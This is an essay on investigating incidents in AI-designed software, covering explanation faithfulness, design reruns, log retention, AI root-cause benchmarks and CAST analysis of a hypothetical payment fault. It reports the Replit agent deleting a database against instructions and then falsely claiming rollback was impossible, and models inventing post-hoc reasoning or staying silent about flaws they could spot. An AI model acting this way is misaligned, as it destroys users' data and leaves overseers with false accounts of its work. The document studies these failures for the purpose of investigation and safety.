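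These experiments may understate how useful a model's reasoning is to an investigator. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it probably can't build a 3,000-line service without working through some of the design in writing. The transcript may therefore be a fairly good guide to the service's main structure, though it's likely to be less reliable on the position of one line, which a model could easily decide without writing anything down.

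If the reasoning never mentions the identifier, the investigator learns very little from it. A stated reason is more useful because the investigator can test it, but it could still be false. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers traced the internal computations of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which it had made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given, though nothing in the text revealed this.

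### Explanations after the failure

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who had told the agent not to change anything without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without authorization and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the database, would not work. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), it said that it had destroyed every version. The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

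The agent's claim about recovery was more dangerous than its claim about panic, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. It was also much easier to check, since nobody knows what observation would count against the claim about panic. It is unclear why the agent was wrong about the rollback. It may have lacked information about Replit's recovery system and answered confidently anyway. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements.

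The agent also apologized at length and called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part. The founder of PocketOS put his agent's written confession in the title of his account. Such confessions are weak evidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to match texts to authors, were shown the correct answers and then explained their reasoning. A model blamed the text or the setup for an error in only 4 of 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4 began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, although in one version of the task it had both the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence. Models seem to accept blame as a matter of style. This can distract from other contributing factors, such as the fact that Replit did not firmly separate its test and live databases until after the incident.

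If an investigator opens a new session three months after the design, the model has no memory of writing the service, so it reads the same code as the investigator and infers a reason for it. If the original session still exists, the model can reread the transcript, but part of it may be gone. Many tools use compaction, which replaces the older part of a session with a shorter version when the session grows too long for the model to handle.

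*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) tested several compaction methods by continuing one session many times from the same point. The agent reached the relevant code with its earlier plan intact in 70 per cent of runs when the method kept its recent prose word for word, compared with 23 per cent when it used the tool's default summary. In one version, the agent could see that it had read a file but not what it had concluded from it. If an engineer asked such an agent for its reasons, even on the same afternoon, the answer would be a guess.

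The best evidence for questioning the designing model comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case, first without the explanation, then with it. The explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of the prediction errors, depending on the model. They helped more than explanations from a different model that had reached the same decision, even when that model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some knowledge of its own tendencies that outsiders lack, so it makes sense to question the model that designed the service and not just whichever one is convenient.

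But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The models in this study gave explanations alongside short decisions, so the results may not carry over to a question asked three months later about one line of code.

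People also rationalize their decisions. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in the 1980s that people use plans only as a rough guide to action, and that their impression of having followed a plan is largely reconstructed afterward. A human designer whose code has charged 1,200 customers twice has good reason to remember making a careful decision. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that doctors and judges also report their own reasoning, yet hospitals and courts still find case notes and written opinions essential for checking their work.

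The comparison with human designers is a fair argument for keeping an AI's explanations, but it has limits. A human designer was present when the decision was made and may remember something that nobody wrote down. Investigators also have long experience of how people shade their accounts, and little experience of how models do. However, they can ask an AI the same question in 50 separate sessions without one answer affecting the next. If it gives five different reasons, none of them deserves much trust. If it gives the same reason every time, the reason is stable but could still be wrong.

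### Running the design task again

Investigators can also have the AI repeat the design work as often as they like, starting from the same specification and files and with no knowledge of the incident. A person who designed the payment service a second time would remember the first attempt and know about the double charges.

Suppose an investigator runs the original task 50 times and tests each resulting service with a slow database. In 18 of them (36 per cent), customers pay twice because each retry has a new identifier. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, puts the underlying rate between about 24 and 50 per cent. The investigator then adds one sentence to the specification: "One order must never lead to more than one charge, even if a response arrives late." In 50 new runs, only one service has the fault. The interval is now roughly 0.4 to 10 per cent, so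 chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

This tests the specification counterfactually. The missing sentence made the fault far more likely, since 36 per cent of runs went wrong without it and only 2 per cent with it. The result also bears on the original failure. Adding the sentence would remove at least 34 of those 36 percentage points, so about 94 per cent of the faulty designs would have been sound. That is well above the 66 per cent threshold Australian transport investigators use for a contributing factor, though with only 50 runs in each condition the true figure could be a good deal lower.

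The added sentence stated what customers need and left the solution to the agent, so the improvement shows that the agent could have designed a sound service if someone had mentioned the requirement. If the sentence had specified creating the identifier before the loop, the improvement would show only that the agent follows instructions. The improvement doesn't show whether the engineer should have thought of the requirement.

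The reruns do not show why the original agent made the error. Of the 50 runs of the old specification, 32 did not contain the fault, so the specification allowed the error but did not make it inevitable. The original agent may have copied a common pattern, misread a file, or had a reason that appears in none of the reruns. The 18 faulty runs may also have gone wrong for different reasons. If none of the 50 runs had contained the fault, the underlying rate could still have been as high as 7 per cent, which is high enough for the fault to have plausibly occurred once.

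The closest published uses of this method are laboratory experiments. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) had each model write three independent solutions to every task, to find out whether the model produced a security flaw consistently or only in one run. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, also changed one condition at a time. They built 20 pairs of tasks from real software projects, in which an agent had to fill in missing code. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Each agent attempted every task five times.

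OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code without the known flaw in 91 per cent of runs when similar code in the project was secure, and in 42 per cent when it was insecure. Across five models, the average drop was 35 percentage points. Adding a general sentence asking for good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in the insecure projects to 68 per cent. An investigator of the payment incident should therefore look at how the company's other services handle retries. If one of them creates a new identifier on each retry, the investigator could correct that service in a copy of the project and run the design task again.

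Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents about their flawed code, in separate copies of the original conversation. When asked to review the code, the agents identified the flaw about 70 per cent of the time, although they had rarely or never warned of it when they delivered the code. When asked why they had written it that way, they said in 76.5 per cent of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere in the project. The reruns support these explanations, because the agents wrote fewer flaws when the similar code was sound. Some runs produced the flaw even then, so the reruns can't confirm any single explanation. But explanations supported by reruns are much better evidence than explanations alone, and investigators could combine the two methods.

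Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest that when an insurance policy excludes failures of the underlying model, claims adjusters may need to rerun the prompts on that model without the customer's software. If the error persists, the model is the more likely source. They expect few claims to be large enough to justify the work.

A rerun is informative only if it uses the same model version, settings, tools and files as the original and includes nothing written after the incident. Model providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Some runs may produce a service that never retries. This avoids double charges, but the investigator learns nothing about identifiers from those runs and needs to count them separately.

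### What companies keep and what they lose

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of incidents into three groups and identifies the records investigators would need to test for each. System factors include training and the system prompt. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors include overlooking or misunderstanding an input. "Cognitive" here describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply that an AI thinks like a person.

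They want developers of AI agents, and the companies that deploy them, to keep three kinds of material:

- Activity logs: every input and output of the model and of the software around it, with the reasoning, the times and the identifiers needed to match them up.
- Information about the system: the exact model version, the random seeds and other settings, and a history of changes to the model and its surrounding software.
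- Information about tools: what the agent tried to do with each one, what came back, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after.

Ezell and colleagues propose that companies include only the non-sensitive parts of this information in public reports and give investigators the rest on request. For serious incidents, that would include access to the same model in the same environment.

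Current coding tools record actions much better than reasons. *Wink* (2026) describes a coding agent whose record includes each request, message, action and result in order. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, most from Claude Code, also had detailed lists of tool calls. But only 11.5 per cent of the sessions contained any separate reasoning, and those entries were typically about 40 characters long, which suggests that the tools had saved summaries of the reasoning. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) proposes letting an experimental coding agent save a change only after linking the change to a hypothesis stated beforehand. This would rule out reasons invented afterwards, although a reason given in advance can still be the wrong one.

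Many records also disappear. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. Under a 30-day rule, the provider would have deleted its copy of the payment transcript about two months before anyone paid twice. The company might still have a copy if the engineer's computer had saved one and nobody had cleared it. Trout and colleagues note that a web page an agent read may also have changed or disappeared by the time an investigator looks for it.

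Providers withdraw old models, and once the one that designed the payment service is unavailable, the investigator can rerun the design task only on a successor, which may behave quite differently. A company can avoid this by using a model it can download and keep, or by running the design task several times while the model is still available and saving the results.

Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping everything. A payment agent's transcript could contain customers' names, passwords and private messages between colleagues, and a large archive of such material is a target for thieves. Trade secrets also limit access. OpenAI gave METR over a thousand transcripts with unedited reasoning, but let it publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of that reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase others. The investigators also had only six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave much of the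 reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. This access was generous by industry standards, and a company with a faulty payment service could hardly expect as much without a legal right to it.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that companies extend when an incident calls for it or when an agent does riskier work. This works when an agent deletes a database, because somebody notices at once, but the default period may end long before a latent fault has any effect. For software that an AI designed, it would be better to keep the instructions, tool calls and model version for as long as the software runs, with personal data removed. Most of this is text and could be stored with the code.

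## Using AI to find the cause

To investigate the payment incident, an engineer has to read 3,000 lines of code, search the logs and run experiments. An AI can do most of this work, even on systems far too large for a person to read. Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents the company is developing to handle complex on-call duties. If an AI can work out how a failed system behaves, it might matter much less that no person ever understood the system.

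### How an AI investigator works

An AI investigator starts from an alert or a complaint and has access to telemetry, the data a running system produces about itself, such as logs, response times and traces that follow one request from program to program. Often it also has the code and a list of recent changes. It proposes explanations, writes queries to test them, reads the results and repeats until it settles on an answer. According to *EviRCA* (2026), letting a model explore raw telemetry this freely is expensive and gives unstable results. Newer systems often have ordinary programs pick out the relevant data first, so the model has less to read.

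Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, describe a system of this kind for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. An investigation there often starts with a short ticket and a recording of several gigabytes. The time on the ticket may be minutes late, and the person who filed it may have added a theory that is wrong. The system works in five steps:

1. An AI separates what the reporter observed from what the reporter thinks caused it.
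2. It searches the logs for the last moment when the truck worked normally and the first error.
3. Ordinary programs select unusual signals and events from the recording, and an AI condenses them into a timeline.
4. Four AI analysts work separately from the same timeline. One builds a fault tree, one uses five whys and similar methods, one traces the code, and one looks for recent changes that could have introduced the fault. If the ticket included a theory, a fifth analyst looks for evidence for and against it, and the others never see it.
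5. The system merges matching explanations, another AI rates them, and a formula ranks them. Explanations that several analysts reached independently move up.

Seegers and colleagues tried this on 12 past incidents, using the code as it stood just before the repair. For comparison, they gave the same incidents to a single agent with the same model and tools. The faulty file was among the top three explanations in 10 cases for the full system and 8 for the single agent. A difference of two cases out of 12 could easily be chance, as they acknowledge. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the full system and $0.94 for the single agent.

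One of the 12 cases shows why the full system hides the reporter's theory from some of its analysts. A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched the search off and hid the edge. The reporter noticed the excess speed and blamed the speed control. The single agent followed the reporter in all three of its explanations. In the full system, only one analyst found the real mechanism. It hadn't seen the reporter's theory, and the formula ranked its explanation third. In another case, the analyst assigned to the reporter's theory produced a correct explanation that all the others had missed.

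The third step can leave a cause out of the timeline if the cause produces no unusual value, because the programs flag departures from normal behaviour. This matters for the payment incident because every identifier in the payment service is valid on its own, and the fault shows only when somebody compares two attempts at the same payment.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers test AI investigators on failures whose causes they already know. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) has 335 failures from three business systems. The AI gets the telemetry for the half hour around a failure and must name one or more of the faulty component, the reason and the time the failure began. A time counts as correct if it is within 60 seconds. In January 2025 the best method got everything right in 11 per cent of cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan,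 2026) cites much higher scores since then.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks the path from cause to symptom as well as the answer, because a correct answer can be a lucky guess. The path can be reconstructed because the faults were inserted deliberately. On average, 11 leading models named at least one correct service in 76.0 per cent of cases, but linked it to the symptom by a path that existed in only 61.5 per cent. About one in five of those correct answers therefore lacked a sound explanation.

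Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests AI models on 59 incidents in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. For each incident, the model searches saved data and lists the components it identifies as responsible. It scores zero if it misses any that were responsible. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so a list of the one true cause and two false ones scores a third. The best model scored 47 per cent in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page now lists a higher score.

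Longer investigations were no more accurate. Models that kept looking tended to add symptoms to their lists of causes, or the tool that the benchmark's builders had used to inject the fault. That tool was also a cause, since nothing would have failed without it. The builders had to decide how far back to trace causes, as investigators do.

An AI working from saved data also can't run experiments. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 90 problems in running systems, where an AI can try things out and has to repair the failure as well as diagnose it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 repair tasks and counts a repair only if it lasts and leaves protected data intact. The results most favorable to AI are in *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?* by Edge Delta, a company that sells AI agents for this work. There the AI has to find one bad code change among dozens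 or hundreds of harmless ones, or report that no change was to blame.

| Benchmark | Latest result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 34 to 47 per cent, depending on the system (best published method) | Gopal and Krishnan, July 2026 |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | 20.7 per cent for the exact set of causes (average of 11 models) | Fang and colleagues, June 2026 |
| ITBench-AA | 56.2 per cent (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |
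| SREGym | 72.6 per cent for diagnosis, 78.5 per cent for repair (best agent on each) | Clark and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Incident-Arena | 64.3 per cent for repair (best agent) | Fu and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Edge Delta's benchmark | 100 per cent (GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) | Edge Delta, October 2026 |

The results vary so much mainly because the tasks and scoring differ. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on Edge Delta's benchmark but isn't in the top three on ITBench-AA. A company also can't assume that the best method overall is the best for its own system. Hu (2026) found in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* that choosing a method by its results on other systems picked the worse one for up to 5 of 11 subsystems.

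Real incidents are usually messier than these tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in existing datasets, the faulty service also had the most prominent symptoms, so simple correlation was enough to find it. OpenRCA gives the AI the half hour to examine. Newer benchmarks include misleading events and delayed effects, and in one of Edge Delta's hardest cases the bad change causes damage about 40 hours after release. In the payment incident the delay was three months. The faulty line was also in the first version, so an AI that looked for a recent bad change would find none and might well end its search at the slow database.

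One of the SREGym problems closely resembles the payment incident. A service waits only 50 milliseconds for a response and retries up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes every request time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage has ended. On problems like this, where a trigger and a resource limit act together, the agents usually found one of the two, but none identified both. The agents ran on models from early 2026, and current models may do better.

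### Two incidents at Anthropic

In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie spoke frankly about using AI in real incidents. He works on the team at Anthropic that keeps Claude running, and by then he was consulting Claude before checking his own dashboards.

On New Year's Eve 2025, requests to the model Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate. It queried the last hour of errors and found a fault in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without causing trouble, so Claude examined some of the failing requests. One contained 22 images. Claude then searched for the senders and found about 200 accounts that had all started that night and were sending exactly 22 images. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts that somebody had created at around nine a minute, with the same pattern of email address.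 The other 3,800 had been dormant since 28 December.

Claude told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie said he would otherwise have reported a bug to the API team and would not have called in the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve. Both findings were useful, because the bug was a latent fault that somebody still had to fix and the fraud explained why it had appeared that night.

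In the second case, Claude repeatedly got the cause wrong. When a language model writes a reply, it stores intermediate results for the text so far in a cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess everything for each new word. If the servers lose this cache, they suddenly have to reprocess many conversations. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and both later fall together. Each time he asked Claude about such a graph, it answered that request volume had increased and that Anthropic needed more servers. He had corrected it six or seven times.

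Claude was right that the servers had more work than they could handle, but it treated the extra work as the original cause, as if customers had become busier. The lost cache had created that work. The counterfactual test separates the two explanations. The errors would not have occurred if the cache had survived, but they would have occurred if the servers had lost the cache while customers sent no more messages than usual. The graph can't show which explanation is correct because its two lines rise together under both. An investigator would need another measurement, such as the number of messages arriving from customers or how often the servers found the data they needed in the cache.

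Adding servers might even have stopped the errors, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, agents whose diagnosis was wrong still repaired the failure in 22 to 62 per cent of cases, depending on the agent and the conditions.

Palcuie could correct this error with a note in Claude's instructions, but he expected Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other situations, and concluded that "we can't trust LLMs for incident response". He also thought a new colleague would easily believe the capacity explanation. Two incidents chosen for a talk can't show how often Claude was right. How he asked may also partly explain why the results differed, since Claude kept querying the data in the first incident, while in the second he asked it to interpret a graph.

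His account is now nine months old, and later models have improved on this kind of mistake. Edge Delta's benchmark includes a cache change that overloads a database and a flash sale that really brings six times the normal traffic. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got both right in every trial. The best models can therefore distinguish the two, at least when somebody has already collected the evidence. In June, however, Hochstein still found AI tools hit-and-miss in live operations (*Dear researchers*, 2026).

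### Supplying the understanding that people lack

The case for relying on AI investigators is that if an AI can build a mental model of a system on demand, nobody needs to have understood the design beforehand. An engineer can't read all of a large system during an investigation, but many copies of an AI can read different parts of it at once.

Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) describes an outage caused by a database query that an AI wrote. The query passed its tests and a thorough review, then overloaded the company's live databases. Grafana's own AI assistant found the cause in 8 minutes, and the engineers on call took 28. But Grafana sells the assistant and chose the incident, so this is an advertisement based on one case. The engineers were also reverting releases and restarting servers during that time. They found the cause without the assistant's help, so its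 speed doesn't seem to have shortened the outage.

The argument also assumes that an AI can learn what it needs from the system alone. Gopal and Krishnan tested something close to this on OpenRCA by giving a model the same evidence with and without written rules about how particular faults show up in that system's data. Rules drawn from one installation raised the share of cases solved on a second installation from 14 to 36 per cent. Prescribing a five-step method of reasoning didn't help and may have made the results worse. They also note that the best published method on OpenRCA scores 34 to 47 per cent with its knowledge base and 10 to 16 per cent without it.

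Real deployments rely on this kind of knowledge too. Palcuie had written Claude a guide to the path that a request takes through Anthropic's servers, and the Volvo analysts load notes on which warnings are harmless. Somebody who understood the system had to supply that information. Nobody understood the payment service well enough to do so, although an AI could draft a guide from the code. Past failures may be another source. A model extracted Gopal and Krishnan's rules from earlier failures with known causes, but a service that has run for three months without an incident has none to learn from.

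### Shared blind spots

The investigating AI may be the same model that designed the system, or a closely related one. Suppose the designing model wrote code that creates the identifier inside the loop because much of the retry code in its training data does the same. An investigating model with similar training might see nothing wrong with that line and attribute the failure to the database.

A model can recognize some of its own faults. Sun and colleagues' coding agents usually identified the flaw when they reviewed their own insecure code. But the agents were already looking at the right piece of code, and the experiment doesn't show whether a different model would have caught the flaws they missed.

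Clark and colleagues' data allow a rough check on whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. To validate their scoring, they had a human expert and three models judge whether 100 diagnoses were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 disagreed with the expert on 15 of them and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on 12, yet the two models disagreed with each other on only 3. If every verdict is a yes or a no, all 12 of Kimi's disagreements must have been among GPT-5.4's 15. Independent errors would have overlapped in about two cases (12 × 0.15 = 1.8).

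How much a second opinion helps therefore depends on which model gives it. Kimi would have caught only 3 of GPT-5.4's 15 errors. The third model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, disagreed with the expert on just 5 diagnoses, and by the same arithmetic it would have caught 11 of the 15. But both other models also made 4 of its 5 errors. Clark and colleagues interpret the close agreement between GPT-5.4 and Kimi as evidence that their checklist determines the verdict and the choice of model matters little. That could explain much of the overlap, and the expert may sometimes have been wrong. Judging a diagnosis is also a different task from making one, but their agents shared habits in diagnosis too. Agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot all pursued the first plausible anomaly they found. When a disk was returning errors, the agents blamed the application's error handling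 and did not propose examining the disk in any of the runs.

This weakens the Volvo system's practice of treating agreement between analysts as support for an explanation. The analysts use different methods, but they all run on one model. If each had a 20 per cent chance of making a certain mistake and their errors were independent, three would make it together in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. If they always made the mistake together, the figure would be 20 per cent.

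Mayne, Kang and colleagues' results are still a reason to ask the model that designed the system about its choices. A different model is better for checking the answer, though it may be less independent than it looks.

### Checking the answer

People can sometimes check an AI's answer without understanding the system. If an AI reports that slow responses and new identifiers together cause the double charges, an engineer can check this with an experiment on a test copy of the service. The result doesn't depend on which model suggested the experiment, so a blind spot that the models share can't make a false explanation pass the test. But the blind spot could still lead every model to miss a second cause, such as a web page that resends orders.

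An AI's explanation is harder to check when nobody can reproduce the failure, because people then have to judge it by reading it. In a study by Seegers and colleagues, two Volvo engineers judged explanations this way for 12 incidents, with the actual repair in front of them. One engineer accepted at least one of the system's top three explanations in 9 incidents, the other in only 4. In three incidents, the system had identified a file or module that the repair changed, but neither engineer accepted its account of what went wrong. Judging an explanation is presumably even harder in a new incident, when there is no repair to compare it with.

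The AI's confidence is little help in judging its explanations. Across all 36 explanations, the Volvo system's confidence scores barely correlated with the engineers' ratings (0.02), although the scores are meant only for ranking explanations of the same incident. Hochstein also finds it hard to tell from a tool's output how much to trust it, and treats the diagnosis as one more signal to weigh against the others.

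The Volvo timelines did better than the explanations. Each engineer judged that the timelines at least narrowed the search to the right area in 9 of the 12 incidents, including two in which neither engineer accepted any explanation. The evidence an AI collects can therefore be useful to an investigator who rejects its conclusion.

### Coordinating the response

Diagnosis is only part of handling an incident. *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), a post on Hochstein's blog, points out that responders usually know different parts of a system, and that somebody has to keep them informed about what is happening and who is trying what. Vendors were selling AI tools to diagnose and repair failures, but Hochstein knew of none that coordinated responders in this way. An AI can summarize the incident for a new responder, but the summary soon goes out of date. A good incident manager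 also notices when a colleague is struggling and steps in before anyone asks.

Colleagues also protect each other from fixation, which is holding on to a theory after it has stopped being productive. Hochstein doubts that any single AI agent will ever escape this completely. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which analysed 48,000 simulated diagnoses, gives his view some support. As Seegers and colleagues summarize it, the paper found that agents rarely gave up an early theory even when later results contradicted it. Using several agents with different starting points can reduce the problem, but they need coordinating too. An agent that changes a setting without telling anyone can mislead everyone else, as the well-meaning colleague did in Google's fictional outage.

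The objection is weaker for the payment service than for most systems, because much of the coordination in an ordinary incident is finding the engineers who know each part, and this service has no such engineers. However good the diagnosis is, a person still has to choose between failed payments and double charges while the cause is still uncertain, tell the bank, and make sure that two agents aren't changing the retry settings at the same time.

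## Explaining how a faulty design came to be accepted

The line that creates the identifier explains why 1,200 customers paid twice, but not how the company came to run that line on live payments for three months. The engineer who approved the code missed the fault, but the only repair this suggests is a more careful engineer. Investigators in aviation and the chemical industry have methods for finding out why nothing else stopped a fault.

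### Accidents as failures of control

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), by Nancy Leveson of MIT, is one of the best-known models of how accidents arise. In STAMP, accidents happen because safety constraints are not enforced effectively. These constraints are rules about what a system must never do, such as let the pressure in a reactor exceed a certain level.

Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* describes an organization as a hierarchy of controllers, which can be managers, operators or programs. Each controller directs the level below and gets feedback about the results. It acts on a process model, its picture of the current state of whatever it controls. In a person, this is a mental model. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) adds that in software it may be just a few variables. Accidents often happen when the process model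 is wrong because feedback was false, late or missing.

The retry code in the payment service is a controller in this sense. Its process model treats a late response as a failed payment, so the code sends a second charge.

No part of the service broke down. The database was slow but correct, and the timeout, the retry and the duplicate check all did what the code specified. Leveson's main example, a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is similar. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic safeguard closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the exhaust system, but this also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The safeguard had worked as its designers intended. Designers and operators both believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.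 Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests.

According to Leveson, most losses involving software come from errors in the requirements. The software does what its developers intended, but they overlooked something about the world it runs in. The payment incident fits this fairly well, since the one-page specification had no rule against charging twice.

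A weakness of STAMP as a theory is that it's hard to imagine an accident that would refute it. Leveson writes that all accidents have the same root cause, an inadequate safety control structure, which is close to a definition. The model's value therefore depends on whether it leads investigators to useful questions. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with older methods exist, and the one she considers most useful, at a fertilizer plant, tested hazard prediction rather than accident investigation.

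### The steps of CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the investigation method that goes with STAMP. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)* summarizes the five steps in Leveson's handbook:

1. Collect the basic facts: the loss, the hazardous state that led to it, the constraint that should have prevented that state, and the events, described without blame.
2. Draw the control structure that existed at the time.
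3. Examine each part of the structure to find out why it didn't prevent the loss.
4. Look for flaws that affect several parts, such as poor communication, economic pressure or changes over time.
5. Recommend changes, assign them to people, and arrange feedback on whether they work.

Investigators start with the physical process and work upwards, adding a controller whenever they need one to explain what happened below it. They write down unanswered questions as they go.

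MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to Comair flight 5191, whose crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short and the aircraft crashed. The crew had not compared their compass heading with the runway's, but several organizations had also relied on safeguards that others had not provided. Construction had changed the route to the correct runway, and the crew's chart still showed the old one. The airport had faxed a notice about this to the airline. The airline left it out of the crew's flight papers and relied on the control tower's recorded broadcast, which did not carry all such notices. The tower had one tired controller doing two jobs. The airport expected pilots to report anything confusing but had set up no way for them to do so.

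### The payment company's control structure

In the payment incident, the loss is the money that 1,200 customers were wrongly charged. The hazardous state is that the service sends a second charge while the first may still succeed. The constraint is that one decision to pay must never lead to more than one charge, however late the response arrives.

Suppose also that one engineer wrote the specification and reviewed the code, that the coding agent wrote the tests, and that the engineer had two hours for the review because management wanted the service live that week.

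Management is at the top of the structure and sets deadlines and staffing. Below it, the engineer gives the specification to the agent, which writes the service and its tests. The same engineer then reviews the code and test results and decides whether the service can go live. Operators run the service and can change its settings or switch it off. Test results, approvals and dashboard figures provide the feedback.

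| Controller | Safety duty | Information it had | Picture of the process | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Allow enough time and skill for checking | Delivery dates and a count of approvals | An approved change is a change that somebody has read | How much of the code anyone read |
| Specification writer | State what the service must never do | Customers' needs and the bank's rules | Charging once is too obvious to write down | Questions about what the page left open |
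| Coding agent | Meet the specification and point out gaps in it | One page, the project's files and test results | A late response is a failed payment | Results from a slow database |
| Reviewer | Reject code that could charge customers wrongly | 3,000 lines, a test report and two hours | The tests cover retries | A list of what the tests left out |
| Tests | Fail if one order leads to two charges | Fast responses and a single identifier for each payment | Payments finish within 5 seconds | Response times from the live system |
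| Operators | Notice wrong charges and stop them | Error rates and response times | A completed charge is a correct charge | An alert when one order leads to two charges |

To fill in the fourth column, investigators would interview the people, but they would have to infer the agent's process model from the code and the transcript. The tests have no beliefs, but the assumptions in them have the same effect as a wrong process model.

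### More than a missed fault

The company had three checks on the agent's work (the specification, the tests and the review), but all three depended on one page of requirements. The agent wrote both the code and the tests from that page, and the engineer reviewed the code with the same requirements in mind. A rule missing from the page was therefore likely to be missing from the code, the tests and the review. Leveson criticizes older safety methods for assuming that errors are independent, and here that assumption would have made the company look much safer than it was.

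The engineer also had only two hours for the review. At 300 lines an hour, that was enough to read 600 lines, or a fifth of the service. Reading four changes of this size a week would take one engineer's entire 40-hour working week. Management could not see this problem because it counted approvals, which did not show whether a review had taken two hours or ten.

An investigator can test whether the fault was missed because of the review process or because of something particular to this review. Suppose 20 engineers who don't know about the incident each get the same code, test report and two hours that the original reviewer had. If two find the fault, missing it is the normal result of such a review, and replacing the engineer would change little. If 17 find it, something was unusual about the original review, and the investigator should find out what. Giving another group ten hours would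 also be useful. If most of them still missed the fault, the case for recommending longer reviews would be weak.

A reviewer can notice a danger that nobody wrote down, but has to pay attention each time. Once somebody has thought of a rule, a test can enforce it on every later version. The company could therefore add a test that checks that one order leads to one charge when the database is slow, and have reviewers spend more of their time on what the specification leaves out. The operators also need an alert for double charges, in case review and testing both fail again.

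These changes may not last if management still rewards speed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that documents and audits can turn into rituals that don't reduce risk. Approving unread code is a good example. They describe a more promising arrangement from software operations called an error budget, in which leaders agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate and hold back new features once a service exceeds that limit. Leaders can overrule the limit, but Kroll and colleagues say the arrangement deliberately makes this difficult. A company could set a similar limit on how much unread code it runs.

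### Asking why it made sense

CAST investigators try to find out why an action made sense to someone at the time, because after an accident almost any decision looks careless. Leveson assumes that hardly anyone does something they expect to cause an accident. She lists influences to look for, including conflicting goals, unwritten rules, pressure to produce, demands on attention, and information that existed but was hard for the person to see.

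It is fairly clear why the engineer accepted the design. The tests had passed, the code contained a duplicate check, the deadline was close, and earlier approvals of this kind had presumably caused no trouble.

Investigators can ask part of the same question about the agent by finding out what information it had, whether its instructions conflicted, and which existing code it might have copied. Unwritten rules may matter even more for an agent than for a person, because a new colleague can learn the company's habits in conversation, while an agent often sees only what is in its files.

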